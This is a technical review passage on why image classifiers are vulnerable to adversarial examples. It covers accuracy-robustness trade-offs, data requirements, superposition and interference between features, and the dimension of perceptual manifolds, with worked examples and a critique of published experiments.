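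$$x_1 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases}, \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1).$$

Suppose $p = 0.95$, $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$. Each weak measurement has the right sign only 51.2% of the time, but their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right for 99.87% of inputs. An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 0.06 can move the mean of every weak measurement from 0.03 to -0.03 for one class, and the reverse for the other. The average is then right for only 0.13% of inputs. A classifier that uses $x_1$ alone is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

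No classifier can have both advantages. After the attack, inputs whose $x_1$ is correct have exactly the same distribution as clean inputs of the other class whose $x_1$ is wrong. The classifier has to treat these two groups alike, so whatever makes it right on one makes it wrong on the other. The attacked group is 19 times as large (95% against 5%). Each percentage point of clean accuracy above 95% therefore costs 19 points of robust accuracy. If $\delta$ is the error rate on clean inputs,

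$$\text{robust accuracy} \leq \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta .$$

A classifier with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76% robust accuracy, and one with 99% has at most 19%. The theorem places no limit on robust accuracy when $p = 1$, because the robust measurement is then enough for perfect accuracy.

Stutz and colleagues object that this attack does not produce proper adversarial examples. In the numbers above, the weak measurements of a typical attacked input favour the other class by about 66 million to one, which outweighs the 19-to-1 evidence from $x_1$. If the correct answer is the class that the data make most probable, then the attack has changed the correct answer. Stutz and colleagues accept that their conclusion depends on this definition. For photographs, people decide the correct answer and mostly ignore faint patterns, so Tsipras and colleagues' reading seems closer to practice.

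Tsipras and colleagues found the same pattern in a linear classifier for the handwritten digits 5 and 7. The classifier was robust after ordinary training on only the features that correlate fairly well with the label. Adding weaker features raised its accuracy and lowered its robustness. This experiment is useful evidence because it doesn't involve adversarial training, which changes many things at once.

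For deep networks, the size of the trade-off between accuracy and robustness depends on the training method. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports results for a fast form of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy was 89.02% and robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 76.14% at a budget of 2/255, compared with 85.71% and 62.12% at 4/255, and 79.81% and 42.43% at 8/255. Plain FGSM training at 8/255 gave no robustness and 84.89% clean accuracy, about ten points below RobustBench's ordinary network of the same design, so adversarial training can reduce accuracy without making a network robust.

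More data can widen or narrow the gap. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, but reduced it with the full datasets. Similar experiments motivated *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020). Far larger datasets have since narrowed the gap on CIFAR-10. Bartoldson and colleagues' network has higher clean and robust accuracy than Mądry and colleagues' network, and its two scores differ by 20 points instead of 43. The newer network is also larger, but Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling formula predicts some improvement from more images alone.

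Part of the measured trade-off therefore came from limited data and training methods. Some may still be unavoidable, since the theorem holds even with unlimited data. *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) found no consensus among researchers on the cause.

### The need for more examples

Robustness can also require more training data even when an accurate and robust classifier exists. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied two classes with normal distributions $x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\theta, \sigma^2 I)$, where $\theta$ has length $\sqrt{d}$.

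Suppose each of 10,000 measurements has a mean of +1 in one class and -1 in the other, with noise of standard deviation $\sigma = 6$. A learner sees one labelled example and uses $w = yx$ as the weights of a linear classifier. The classifier gets about 99.7% of new inputs right, even though noise makes up most of a typical weight. The noise in the weights is independent of the noise in a new input, so their products largely cancel when the classifier sums over all the measurements. An attacker who knows the weights can align the perturbation with all of them, including their noise. An L-infinity perturbation of size 0.5 chosen this way reduces accuracy to almost zero. If the learner averages $yx$ over ten examples, accuracy under the same attack is about 86%, and with twenty it is 99.9%.

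Schmidt and colleagues proved that no other learning algorithm could avoid this need. For a budget $\epsilon$ within a suitable range, the number of examples $n$ needed for robustness satisfies

$$\frac{c\,\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d} \leq n \leq c'\,\epsilon^2\sqrt{d},$$

where $c$ and $c'$ are constants, although one example is enough for good clean accuracy. With too few examples, the learner's best estimate of each class mean is so close to zero that the attacker can shift both classes to the same place. The perturbation depends on the examples and not on the algorithm, so it defeats everything trained on them. Limited data could therefore contribute to transfer between networks with the same training set. It explains less well why perturbations also transfer between networks trained on different images.

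A second model shows that the extra examples are not always necessary. Each of its measurements is either +1 or -1 and matches the class pattern slightly more often than not. A linear classifier still needs many examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds every measurement to the nearer of +1 and -1 undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, so one example is enough for robustness as well.

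If the same holds for real images, a thresholding layer should help on MNIST, where nearly all pixels are black or white, but not on CIFAR-10, which has many intermediate colours. Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of an MNIST network with a fixed thresholding layer that ignores small departures from black. The network needed significantly fewer training images to become robust, while a similar change made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. Gradient masking alone is unlikely to explain the MNIST result, because the layer removes small changes to black pixels rather than just hiding the gradient.

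On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network fitted the training images almost perfectly even under attack, but it classified only 47% of test images correctly under attack. So the network was large enough to be robust on the images it had seen, but that robustness did not generalise to new ones.

### Gradients that people can recognise

For an ordinary network, the gradient of the loss with respect to an image looks like noise. Tsipras and colleagues found that in adversarially trained networks the gradient follows edges and other visible features. When they allowed adversarial perturbations much larger than those used in training, the perturbed images often looked like members of another class. Researchers have since used the gradients of robust classifiers to generate images, though those classifiers were not trained to do so.

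Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, attribute this to a lack of sensitivity off the data manifold. They split the gradient of a class score $f$ into a part along the manifold and a part perpendicular to it, and measure the perpendicular share:

$$\rho = \frac{\|\nabla^{\mathrm{off}} f(x)\|^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}.$$

A network is nearly linear over short distances, so $\rho$ is also the fraction of its sensitivity to random noise that comes from off-manifold noise. A network insensitive to off-manifold noise must have a gradient that points along the manifold, where changes look like natural variation. Shamir and colleagues' ratio of 5.59 for CIFAR-10 corresponds to a $\rho$ of about 0.97, so almost all of an ordinary network's gradient points off the manifold.

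Training for robustness penalises sensitivity in every direction, so it isn't obvious why it should affect off-manifold directions most. Srinivas and colleagues use a simple penalty on the gradient to suggest a reason:

$$L + \lambda\|\nabla^{\mathrm{on}} f\|^2 + \lambda\|\nabla^{\mathrm{off}} f\|^2 .$$

A classifier needs some sensitivity along the manifold to tell the classes apart, but none off it. As $\lambda$ grows, training should first reduce the off-manifold sensitivity, with little loss of accuracy. Accuracy should then fall as training reduces the on-manifold sensitivity.

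In ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with each of three methods, sensitivity to random off-manifold changes fell first, while on-manifold sensitivity stayed about the same. Under stronger penalties, on-manifold sensitivity fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply with it. Networks with intermediate robustness had gradients that most resembled those of a diffusion model, which learns what natural images look like. The gradients of weakly robust and excessively robust networks were less recognisable.

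The data manifold includes variation that doesn't help to identify the class, such as natural changes to the background of a bird photograph. Srinivas and colleagues therefore propose that recognisable gradients lie on a smaller "signal manifold", which excludes such variation. They tested this by adding an irrelevant letter "A" to MNIST images. An ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger in an adversarially trained network.

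The evidence supports the proposed sequence, but Srinivas and colleagues don't have a rigorous theory of why robust training produces it. Their manifold is an autoencoder's approximation, so faint but useful patterns may count as off-manifold. This might be why the fast-trained network above is almost six points less accurate than an ordinary network at a budget of only 2/255. At that budget, a purely off-manifold correction should reduce accuracy only slightly.

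Recognisable gradients also help to explain when attacks affect people. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a study by Gaziv and colleagues in which perturbations fooled people more easily if the attacked network had first been made robust. This would be expected if the attack follows features that people can see.

### Standards for an explanation

Researchers can make almost any explanation fit facts they already know, so a better test is whether it predicts the direction and size of perturbations before anyone runs an attack. Ford and colleagues' formula uses the error rate in noise to predict roughly how far away the nearest error is, but not in which direction. The linearity explanation gives a direction, the sign of the gradient, but PGD often finds a better one. A full account of adversarial examples in photographs would have to derive both direction and size from measurements of the data,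 the network or its training.

The explanation should also hold up in an experiment that changes only the proposed cause. Crawford and colleagues come fairly close to this in a test of whether adversarial examples have two different causes. They distinguish examples that manipulate non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots of a single network. To tell them apart, they train four copies of the network from different random starting weights and measure how much the perturbation changes the copies' average output. They divide this change by the typical difference in output between clean images of the two classes. A value near 0 indicates a bug, and a value near 1 means the perturbation changes the copies' output about as much as a real change of class would.

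They then used sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which trains a network to keep a low loss when its weights $w$ change slightly:

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|v\| \leq r} L(w+v, x, y)\Big].$$

On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 1/255, SAM raised robust accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1%. The share of successful attacks that scored below 0.10 fell from 64.3% to 27.8%. But the average L2 perturbation needed to manipulate features stayed at 0.38, compared with 1.61 for an adversarially trained network. SAM removed many bugs but left the features about as fragile as before, which is good evidence that bugs and features have partly different causes. However, the test depends on equating features with whatever transfers between copies, and Crawford and colleagues regard bugs and features as ends of a spectrum.

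An explanation is also more informative if it predicts when vulnerability should be absent. Schmidt and colleagues' thresholding experiment is a good model because they predicted both where thresholding would help and where it would not. The theorem about concentric spheres meets this standard too, because it allows a classifier with no errors to be robust. The claim that high dimension causes adversarial examples is too vague to test unless it specifies the dimension and the conditions under which a high-dimensional classifier would be safe.

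Even a successful test may support a weaker claim than researchers want to make. A sufficient cause produces vulnerability whenever it is present, as fitting wrong labels did in Nakkiran's black and white images. A necessary cause is one without which vulnerability cannot occur. Wrong labels are not necessary, because Sanyal and colleagues found that removing them did not make networks robust. The two terms are easy to confuse when a claim is about robustness instead of vulnerability. Salvatore and colleagues argue that low-dimensional perceptual manifolds are necessary for robustness. If so, high-dimensional ones are sufficient for vulnerability, but other causes could still make a network with low-dimensional manifolds vulnerable.

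It is harder to show that something is the main cause, accounting for most of the vulnerability in ordinary networks, because causes can overlap. Suppose that within some perturbation budget, 80% of images have an adversarial example due to bugs, 90% have one due to non-robust features, and 75% have both. Robust accuracy is then 5%. Removing only the bugs raises it to 10%, and removing only the non-robust features raises it to 20%, but removing both raises it to 100%. Either experiment alone would make a major cause look minor. Measuring the distance to the nearest error of each type would give a clearer answer.

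The choice of attack also affects how often bugs are found. PGD mostly finds features. At a budget of 8/255, only 0.2% of its successful attacks on Crawford and colleagues' ordinary network scored below 0.10. This does not show that bugs are rare, because at the same budget Nakkiran's attack found, for almost every image, an example that fooled one network and seldom transferred to others.

Gorton and Lewis take seriously the possibility that superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples. But they can vary superposition directly only in toy models, and they acknowledge that they cannot yet measure how much it contributes in real networks.

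## Interference between represented features as a common cause

Gorton and Lewis propose that superposition causes adversarial examples. A layer represents a feature, a property of the input such as a wheel or a floppy ear, as a direction in its activations. A layer with $d$ units can have only $d$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with $d$. In superposition, a layer uses such directions to represent more than $d$ features, so some of them have to overlap.

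### What an overlap costs

Suppose the layer represents feature $i$ by a direction $v_i$ of length 1, and that $a_i$ is how strongly the input activates it. The layer's activations are then the sum $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$. To read off feature $j$, later layers project $h$ onto $v_j$, which gives

$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \, (v_j^\top v_i) .$$

The first term is the feature's own activation. The sum is interference from the other active features, each of which contributes in proportion to its overlap with $v_j$.

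Interference does little harm on ordinary inputs because most features are inactive most of the time. Suppose 100 features each overlap a target feature by 0.1. If two of them are fully active, with a strength of 1, they add 0.2 to the target's readout, and the network can cancel this with a bias of −0.2. An attacker can instead raise all 100 features by 0.05. None is noticeably active, but together they add $100 \times 0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.5$, and 0.3 remains after the bias.

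How much the attacker gains from the overlaps depends on the threat model. If each feature can change by at most 0.05, raising the target feature alone adds only 0.05, so the overlaps make the attack eleven times stronger. If the limit is on L2 length instead, the gain is smaller. The 100 small changes have a combined length of 0.5, and a change of that length to the target alone would also add 0.5. The best mixture of the two adds 0.71. In general, if $M$ features of length 1 spread evenly over $d$ dimensions, overlaps multiply the largest L2 effect on one readout by $\sqrt{M/d}$, which grows slowly with $M$. These calculations assume that the attacker can set features directly, but a real attacker can only change them through the pixels.

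### Superposition in toy models

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied networks small enough to show every overlap. The input $x$ is a list of $n$ features, each of which is zero with probability $S$ (the sparsity) and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into $m$ hidden units and tries to rebuild it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b) .$$

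Column $W_i$ is the direction that represents feature $i$. With five features, two hidden units and no sparsity, the network represented the two most important features at right angles and ignored the rest. At 80% sparsity it represented four features in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

The loss of a version without the ReLU shows the trade-off. If $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$, that loss behaves like

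$$\sum_i I_i \big(1 - \|W_i\|^2\big)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j \,(W_j^\top W_i)^2 .$$

The first sum falls when the network represents more features, and the second rises when their directions overlap. Without a ReLU, the benefit of representing extra features never outweighs the overlap. The ReLU changes this because it sets negative outputs to zero, so a negative overlap causes no error when only one feature is active, which is usually the case with sparse data.

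Since a represented feature has a column of length about 1 and an ignored one has a column of length about 0, Elhage and colleagues measured superposition by

$$\text{features per dimension} = \frac{\|W\|_F^2}{m} .$$

They then attacked the networks with perturbations a tenth as long as the average input. Gradient attacks worked poorly on very sparse data because the ReLU outputs were nearly always zero. They therefore derived the best attack on each feature analytically and used the most harmful one. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. They point out that more data may not help, since superposition can remain the best solution for sparse features even with unlimited data. That would make this vulnerability a different problem from the shortage of examples that Schmidt and colleagues analysed.

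Elhage and colleagues were reluctant to say how much of this carries over to practical networks. The task also differs from classification, because a network that reconstructs its input has no classes or decision boundary. "Vulnerability" here means a larger reconstruction error, which isn't an adversarial example in the formal sense.

### Changing superposition and robustness in turn

A correlation between superposition and vulnerability could have several causes, so Gorton and Lewis changed superposition and measured vulnerability, and vice versa. They used the same kind of network, with 100 equally important features and 20 hidden units.

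In the first experiment, Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks on data of increasing sparsity, which increases superposition. They attacked each network by adding a little noise, to avoid masked gradients, and then taking a single gradient step. Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where the features were arranged in opposite pairs. The experiment varied superposition only indirectly, by changing the data. Gorton and Lewis argue that sparser data should make a network *harder* to attack, because fewer ReLUs are active to pass on a perturbation, so the comparison probably understates the effect of superposition.

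In the second experiment, Gorton and Lewis trained networks on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs. At a given sparsity, these networks were less vulnerable than ordinary ones and had fewer features per dimension. In one pair that they examined closely, the average overlap in the ordinary network was about twice that in the robust one. Because this comparison holds the data fixed, it is a useful check on the first experiment. But the robust networks were often more robust than expected from their level of superposition. Gorton and Lewis suspect that the pattern of overlaps matters as well as the number of features, and the dip also suggests this.

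Their formula for features per dimension should divide $\|W\|_F^2$ by the number of hidden units, 20, as in Elhage and colleagues' definition. The printed version divides by $n$, which means the number of dimensions in their background section but the number of features, 100, in their description of the experiment. Dividing by 100 would give at most about 1, however many features the network represented, whereas dividing by 20 allows values up to about 5.

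Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, repeated the second experiment and did divide by 20. Adversarial training again reduced superposition, by making the network drop features altogether. To find out which ones, Elimadi built data with 30 "robust" features scaled up to a maximum of 6 and 70 "non-robust" ones scaled down to a maximum of 0.2. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 small features at all four sparsity levels tested, while the ordinary network dropped none at the two highest levels.

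This result fits the account of Ilyas and colleagues, but the experiment's design almost guarantees it. The attacker's budget was a tenth of the average input length, which depends mostly on the large features. At 90% sparsity the budget is roughly 0.9, over four times the greatest value a small feature can take, so a network under attack gains little from representing one. Elimadi also chose sparsity levels at which adversarial training was already known to make the network drop more features. The link is weaker still because the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues help to predict a label, and this experiment has no labels. The experiment shows how adversarial training *could* reduce superposition, by removing features that are too small to defend.

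### Deriving the best perturbation

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, moved the problem to classification. In their synthetic task, each input value is evidence for one class, and the correct class is the one with the largest total. Unlike with photographs, the researchers can recompute the correct class after every perturbation.

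Their network compresses the input into $m$ dimensions, fewer than the number of classes, with an encoder matrix $W_e$. It then scores class $c$ by $z_c = w_c^\top W_e x$, where $w_c$ is the direction that stands for the class. Suppose an attacker wants to raise the score of a target class $t$ relative to the source class $s$ with a perturbation of L2 length at most $\epsilon$. Stevinson and colleagues prove that the best choice is

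$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_t - w_s) .$$

The perturbation changes the difference between the two scores by $(w_t - w_s)^\top W_e \delta = g^\top \delta$, where $g = W_e^\top (w_t - w_s)$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this change is at most $\epsilon \|g\|$, and it reaches that value only when $\delta$ points along $g$.

In trained networks, the encoder represents the evidence for each class $c$ along nearly the same direction as the classifier's weight vector $w_c$. An attack that pushes an input from class $s$ toward class $t$ should therefore change the evidence for every class $c$ in proportion to $w_c^\top(w_t - w_s)$, even when $c$ is unrelated to $s$ or $t$.

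A network with three classes and two dimensions shows why interference lets a small perturbation fool it. Let the class directions be $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, and let the input contain evidence of 0.5, 0.6 and 0 for the three classes. The network scores class 1 at 0.5 and class 2 at 0.6, so it correctly answers class 2. The most effective perturbation of length 0.08 towards class 1 changes the evidence to about 0.54, 0.56 and 0.06. Class 2 still has the most evidence, but the new evidence for class 3 adds 0.04 to the score of class 1 and subtracts 0.04 from the score of class 2. The scores become 0.58 and 0.52, so the network answers class 1.

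Half of this perturbation's squared length is a real change in the evidence for classes 1 and 2, and the other half acts only through interference. A perturbation that works partly by interference can therefore still contain true evidence for its target, which may explain how a network trained on mislabelled attack images could learn the right classes.

The example also refines the explanation based on low-rank weights. If the third direction were $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ instead, class 3 would overlap equally with classes 1 and 2, and changing the evidence for class 3 would not affect the choice between them. Both networks represent three classes in two dimensions, so they have the same rank, but the best attack from class 2 to class 1 differs between them.

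Stevinson and colleagues compared the formula's predictions with the perturbations that PGD found. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. For random directions it was 0. The close match confirms the algebra but provides little evidence about superposition, because PGD follows gradients, and in a linear network $g$ is the gradient of the difference between the two scores whether or not any features overlap. Even an attack that uses no gradients, such as Square Attack, has to move partly along $g$ to succeed, and its similarity with 90 classes was 0.55.

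Their tests without superposition are much better evidence. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned directions at right angles, and 1,000 attempted attacks produced no adversarial example, because any perturbation that changed the network's answer also changed the correct class. With two dimensions, robust accuracy fell from 98.7% for two classes to 75.8% for four, 31.0% for six and 11.1% for eight. A network with five dimensions and ten classes still had a robust accuracy of 87.2%, so the crowding of the classes evidently matters more here than their number.

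### From correlated data to transfer

The same algebra gives a reason for transfer. Suppose a second network has the same arrangement of directions as the first, only rotated, so that its encoder is $QW_e$ and its class directions are $Qw_c$ for some rotation or reflection $Q$. Its best perturbation is

$$(QW_e)^\top (Qw_t - Qw_s) = W_e^\top Q^\top Q (w_t - w_s) = W_e^\top (w_t - w_s),$$

because $Q^\top Q$ is the identity matrix. The two networks may have entirely different weights, yet the same perturbation is best against both.

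Whether separately trained networks arrange their features in the same way depends on the data, because correlations between features restrict the arrangements a network can learn. Elhage and colleagues found that features that tend to occur together take directions at right angles if there is room and point in similar directions if there isn't. Features that never occur together tend to point in opposite directions.

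Stevinson and colleagues tested this with three versions of their task. In the first, all the evidence was independent; in the second, the evidence came in pairs that appeared together; and in the third, the classes formed a ring in which neighbours often appeared together. They trained ten networks on each version, from different random starting weights, and compared all 45 pairs of networks. Similarity in the table is the correlation between two networks' patterns of overlap.

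| Correlations in the data | Similarity, 6 classes in 2 dimensions | Similarity, 90 classes in 30 dimensions | Transfer of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 0.17 | 5% |
| Pairs | 0.47 | 0.25 | 33% |
| Ring | 0.92 | 0.80 | 98% |

This is the most distinctive result in favour of the interference account, because it links transfer to something the experimenters controlled. The account also connects several kinds of explanation. Correlations in the data shape how represented features are arranged, and a shortage of dimensions forces some features to overlap. The overlaps determine which perturbations work, and networks trained on similar data share those overlaps. Stevinson and colleagues add that such perturbations will generally lie off the data manifold, because they activate features in combinations that never occur with natural inputs.

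They also conjecture that larger networks still have the problem because, although they have more room for features, they also represent more of them. That would fit with robustness improving only slowly with scale, but their only evidence is indirect, such as the larger dictionaries that researchers need to describe the features of larger models.

### Image classifiers with and without a bottleneck

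The synthetic networks are linear and have only two layers. To test the account on photographs, Stevinson and colleagues trained 12-layer vision transformers and inserted a narrow layer, or bottleneck, just before the class scores. The ten class directions of CIFAR-10 have to overlap heavily in a two-dimensional bottleneck but need not overlap at all in a ten-dimensional one.

For each successful attack, the researchers compared how much the perturbation changed each class's score, estimated from the gradient at the original image, with the change predicted from the class directions alone, $w_c^\top(w_t - w_s)$. They left out the source class $s$ and the target class $t$, which would have matched automatically. In one example, an attack that made the model classify a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as predicted from the overlaps between class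 directions.

The table gives the results for CIFAR-10. The PGD attack had an L-infinity budget of 2/255.

| Bottleneck dimensions | Average overlap of class directions | Correlation between profiles | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

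The correlation fell in the same way on three other datasets, though only from 0.61 to 0.34 on CIFAR-100. A ResNet-50 with the same bottlenecks kept 94.5% to 97.2% accuracy while its correlation fell from 0.80 to 0.33, so the low clean accuracy in two dimensions doesn't explain the trend.

The number of dimensions alone would produce part of this trend. If the class directions are spread evenly, the correlation is roughly the cosine of the angle between the direction in which an attack moves the activations and the predicted direction, $w_t - w_s$. An attack that moved the activations at random, but always favoured the target over the source, would have an average cosine of about 0.64 in two dimensions and 0.26 in ten. The measured 0.89 is well above chance, so the prediction is somewhat informative, but the fall from 0.89 to 0.16 overstates how much depends on interference.

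The last column is a greater difficulty. Widening the bottleneck from two dimensions to ten cut the average overlap to a fifth, yet accuracy under attack rose by only about two percentage points. As a share of clean accuracy, it fell from 20% to 15%. Stevinson and colleagues argue from these figures that vulnerability isn't a side effect of reduced capacity, because the wider bottleneck did improve accuracy on images with ordinary corruptions such as blur, from 50.2% to 77.2%. But removing most of the interference between classes did almost nothing to protect the network, although it had eliminated adversarial examples in the synthetic task.

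Interference in earlier layers could explain the vulnerability that remains. Ordinary classifiers may also use far fewer dimensions than they have. A ResNet-18 has 512 dimensions before its class scores, too few for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet to have separate directions but plenty for the ten of CIFAR-10. Stevinson and colleagues therefore trained transformers without a bottleneck at increasing levels of weight decay. At the strongest setting, six dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the final layer, and the correlation between the profiles was 0.79. At the weakest, which they used for their other classifiers, 29 dimensions were needed to account for the same share, and the correlation was 0.14. Strong regularisation can evidently create a bottleneck, but at the weakest setting interference between class directions predicted very little.

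The explanation of transfer also has a gap. Stevinson and colleagues found that transformers trained on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights developed similar overlaps, such as "cat" lying close to "dog". But when they started from a model already trained on millions of other images, accuracy was near 100% and the order of the classes varied randomly between runs. They attribute the shared pattern in the other networks to the pairs of classes those networks confuse. If so, attacks should transfer less well between highly accurate networks, at least through the final layer. They measured transfer only in the synthetic task, so this prediction is untested.

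They conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. An attack exploits whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation, and in some networks that may be something other than superposition.

### Does adversarial training reduce superposition in real networks?

Gorton and Lewis could run only one of their two experiments on a practical network, because nobody can yet control the amount of superposition throughout such a network. They took four ResNet18 models that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, one normally and three against L2 attacks of increasing size, and checked whether superposition differed between them.

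Because the true features of such a network are unknown, Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn to rebuild a layer's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. When 8, 16 or 32 directions were allowed, the autoencoders rebuilt the activations of more robust models more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, since a layer with fewer features and less interference should be easier to rebuild, and they could think of no other explanation. Another possible explanation is that the more robust models use fewer directions, without any difference in superposition. If one network uses 200 directions at right angles to each other and another uses only 50, neither has any superposition, but eight directions will generally capture more of the second network's activity.

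They also counted the dictionary features that were active on clean and attacked images. In the last stage of the network, the count was 126 for clean images, 128 under FGSM and 351 under PGD. The count should rise if attacks work by activating many overlapping features. But the autoencoders were trained on ordinary images, so they might need more features to describe any unusual activation. The count also barely changed under FGSM, which fits this explanation poorly unless most of the FGSM attacks failed.

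The strongest reply to the superposition hypothesis comes from Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. They also used sparse autoencoders, but counted features by how evenly a layer uses them. If $p_i$ is the share of the total activation that belongs to dictionary feature $i$, the number of effective features is

$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big) .$$

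Four features with equal shares of the activation count as 4. If one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, they count as about 1.2. Dividing this count, $F$, by the number of neurons gives the measure of superposition. In toy models, where the right answer is known, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with a direct measurement.

If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce superposition. Bereska and colleagues found that it could either reduce or increase it, depending on the task and the network. With only two classes of MNIST or Fashion-MNIST to tell apart, adversarial training increased the number of effective features, sometimes doubling it. With ten classes, it could reduce the number by up to 60%. Networks with a single layer of 8 units lost features on every task, while those with 512 units gained them even with ten classes. In a ResNet-18 trained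 on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost features and the later ones gained many, though fewer when the network was narrower.

These results don't necessarily contradict those of Gorton and Lewis. A toy network with 100 features and 20 units is short of capacity, and a ResNet18 that has to recognise ImageNet's 1,000 classes probably is too. Bereska and colleagues would also expect adversarial training to remove features under those conditions. A higher feature count also doesn't necessarily mean more interference, because a layer of 512 units that goes from 100 effective features to 200 can still keep them all at right angles.

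The findings show that networks don't always become robust by representing fewer features. They also make the autoencoder evidence harder to interpret, because two measures built on the same tool gave different results for two ResNet-18s, and the studies also used different datasets and attacks. Applying both measures to the same set of robust networks would at least show whether the results differ because of the networks or because of how features are counted. Measuring the overlaps between dictionary directions, weighted by how often an attack activates them together, would test the interference account more directly.

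## Dimension and distance as a common account

Interference is hard to measure in a practical network because nobody has a full list of its features. Salvatore and colleagues study a network's inputs instead. They find that the images an ordinary network would confidently assign to a given class extend in almost every direction through the space of possible images. They propose that this is why adversarial examples exist. If the images that a network classifies as "cat" spread through nearly the whole space, every picture of a truck must have one of them close by.

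### Sampling a perceptual manifold

For images of $d$ values, the perceptual manifold of a class $c$ is

$$\mathrm{PM}_c = \{x \in [0,1]^d : p(c \mid x) > 0.9\},$$

where $p(c \mid x)$ is the network's confidence that $x$ belongs to $c$. To find members of this set, Salvatore and colleagues start from pure noise, with every value drawn at random between 0 and 1. They change the image step by step along the gradient that raises the network's confidence in the class, clip the values back to the allowed range after each step, and stop as soon as the confidence passes 0.9. The procedure is like PGD without a perturbation budget. For CIFAR-10 they collected a million samples per class.

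They estimated the dimension of the samples in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances $\lambda_j$ of the samples along their main directions:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2} .$$

If four directions each have a variance of 3, the ratio is $144/36 = 4$. If the variances are 9, 1, 1 and 1, the total is the same but the ratio is $144/84$, or about 1.7, because one direction accounts for most of the variation.

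The other method, two nearest neighbours (2NN), divides each sample's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to the nearest. In $k$ dimensions, half of these ratios should be below $2^{1/k}$, which is 2 on a line, 1.035 in 20 dimensions and 1.0014 in 500. Salvatore and colleagues fit the whole distribution of ratios to estimate $k$. The estimate is too low unless the number of samples grows exponentially with the dimension, and the estimate for the networks was still rising at a million samples. The 2NN figures for perceptual manifolds are therefore lower bounds.

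| Network | Values per image | PR, network | PR, natural images | 2NN, network | 2NN, natural images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 | at least 500 | about 20 |
| Most robust, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 | at least 150 | about 24 |
| CLIP, small images | 3,072 | about 2,650 | 10 to 11 | at least 412 | 21 to 23 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 | not measured | not measured |
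| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 | at least 3,450 | about 45 |

Salvatore and colleagues call this gap between networks and natural images "exponential misalignment" because the number of distinguishable images grows exponentially with dimension. If each dimension has only two distinguishable levels, a 10-dimensional set holds 1,024 images and a 3,060-dimensional set holds about $10^{921}$.

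CLIP learns to match images with captions and has no fixed classes, so Salvatore and colleagues counted an image as a confident match if the cosine similarity between CLIP's codes for the image and the caption was at least 0.6. The measured dimension was about the same for "a photo of a bedroom" as for a caption of random letters, and all the samples looked like noise. This is good evidence that an optimiser can reach a very high CLIP score for almost any caption, but weaker evidence about how CLIP scores photographs. Photographs of cats typically score only about 0.3 for a caption such as "an image of a cat", while noise scores about 0.25, so a threshold of 0.6 excludes most ordinary photographs of cats from CLIP's "cat" manifold.

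### Robust networks

If the proposal is right, more robust networks should have perceptual manifolds that are lower in dimension and farther from a typical image. Both predictions held across 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, and robust ImageNet networks showed the same trends. The search moved a random image by a squared L2 distance close to zero in the networks with the highest dimensions and about 600 in those with the lowest. In a check with the "truck" class, distances from photographs of other classes were slightly shorter than distances from noise, and the two correlated strongly.

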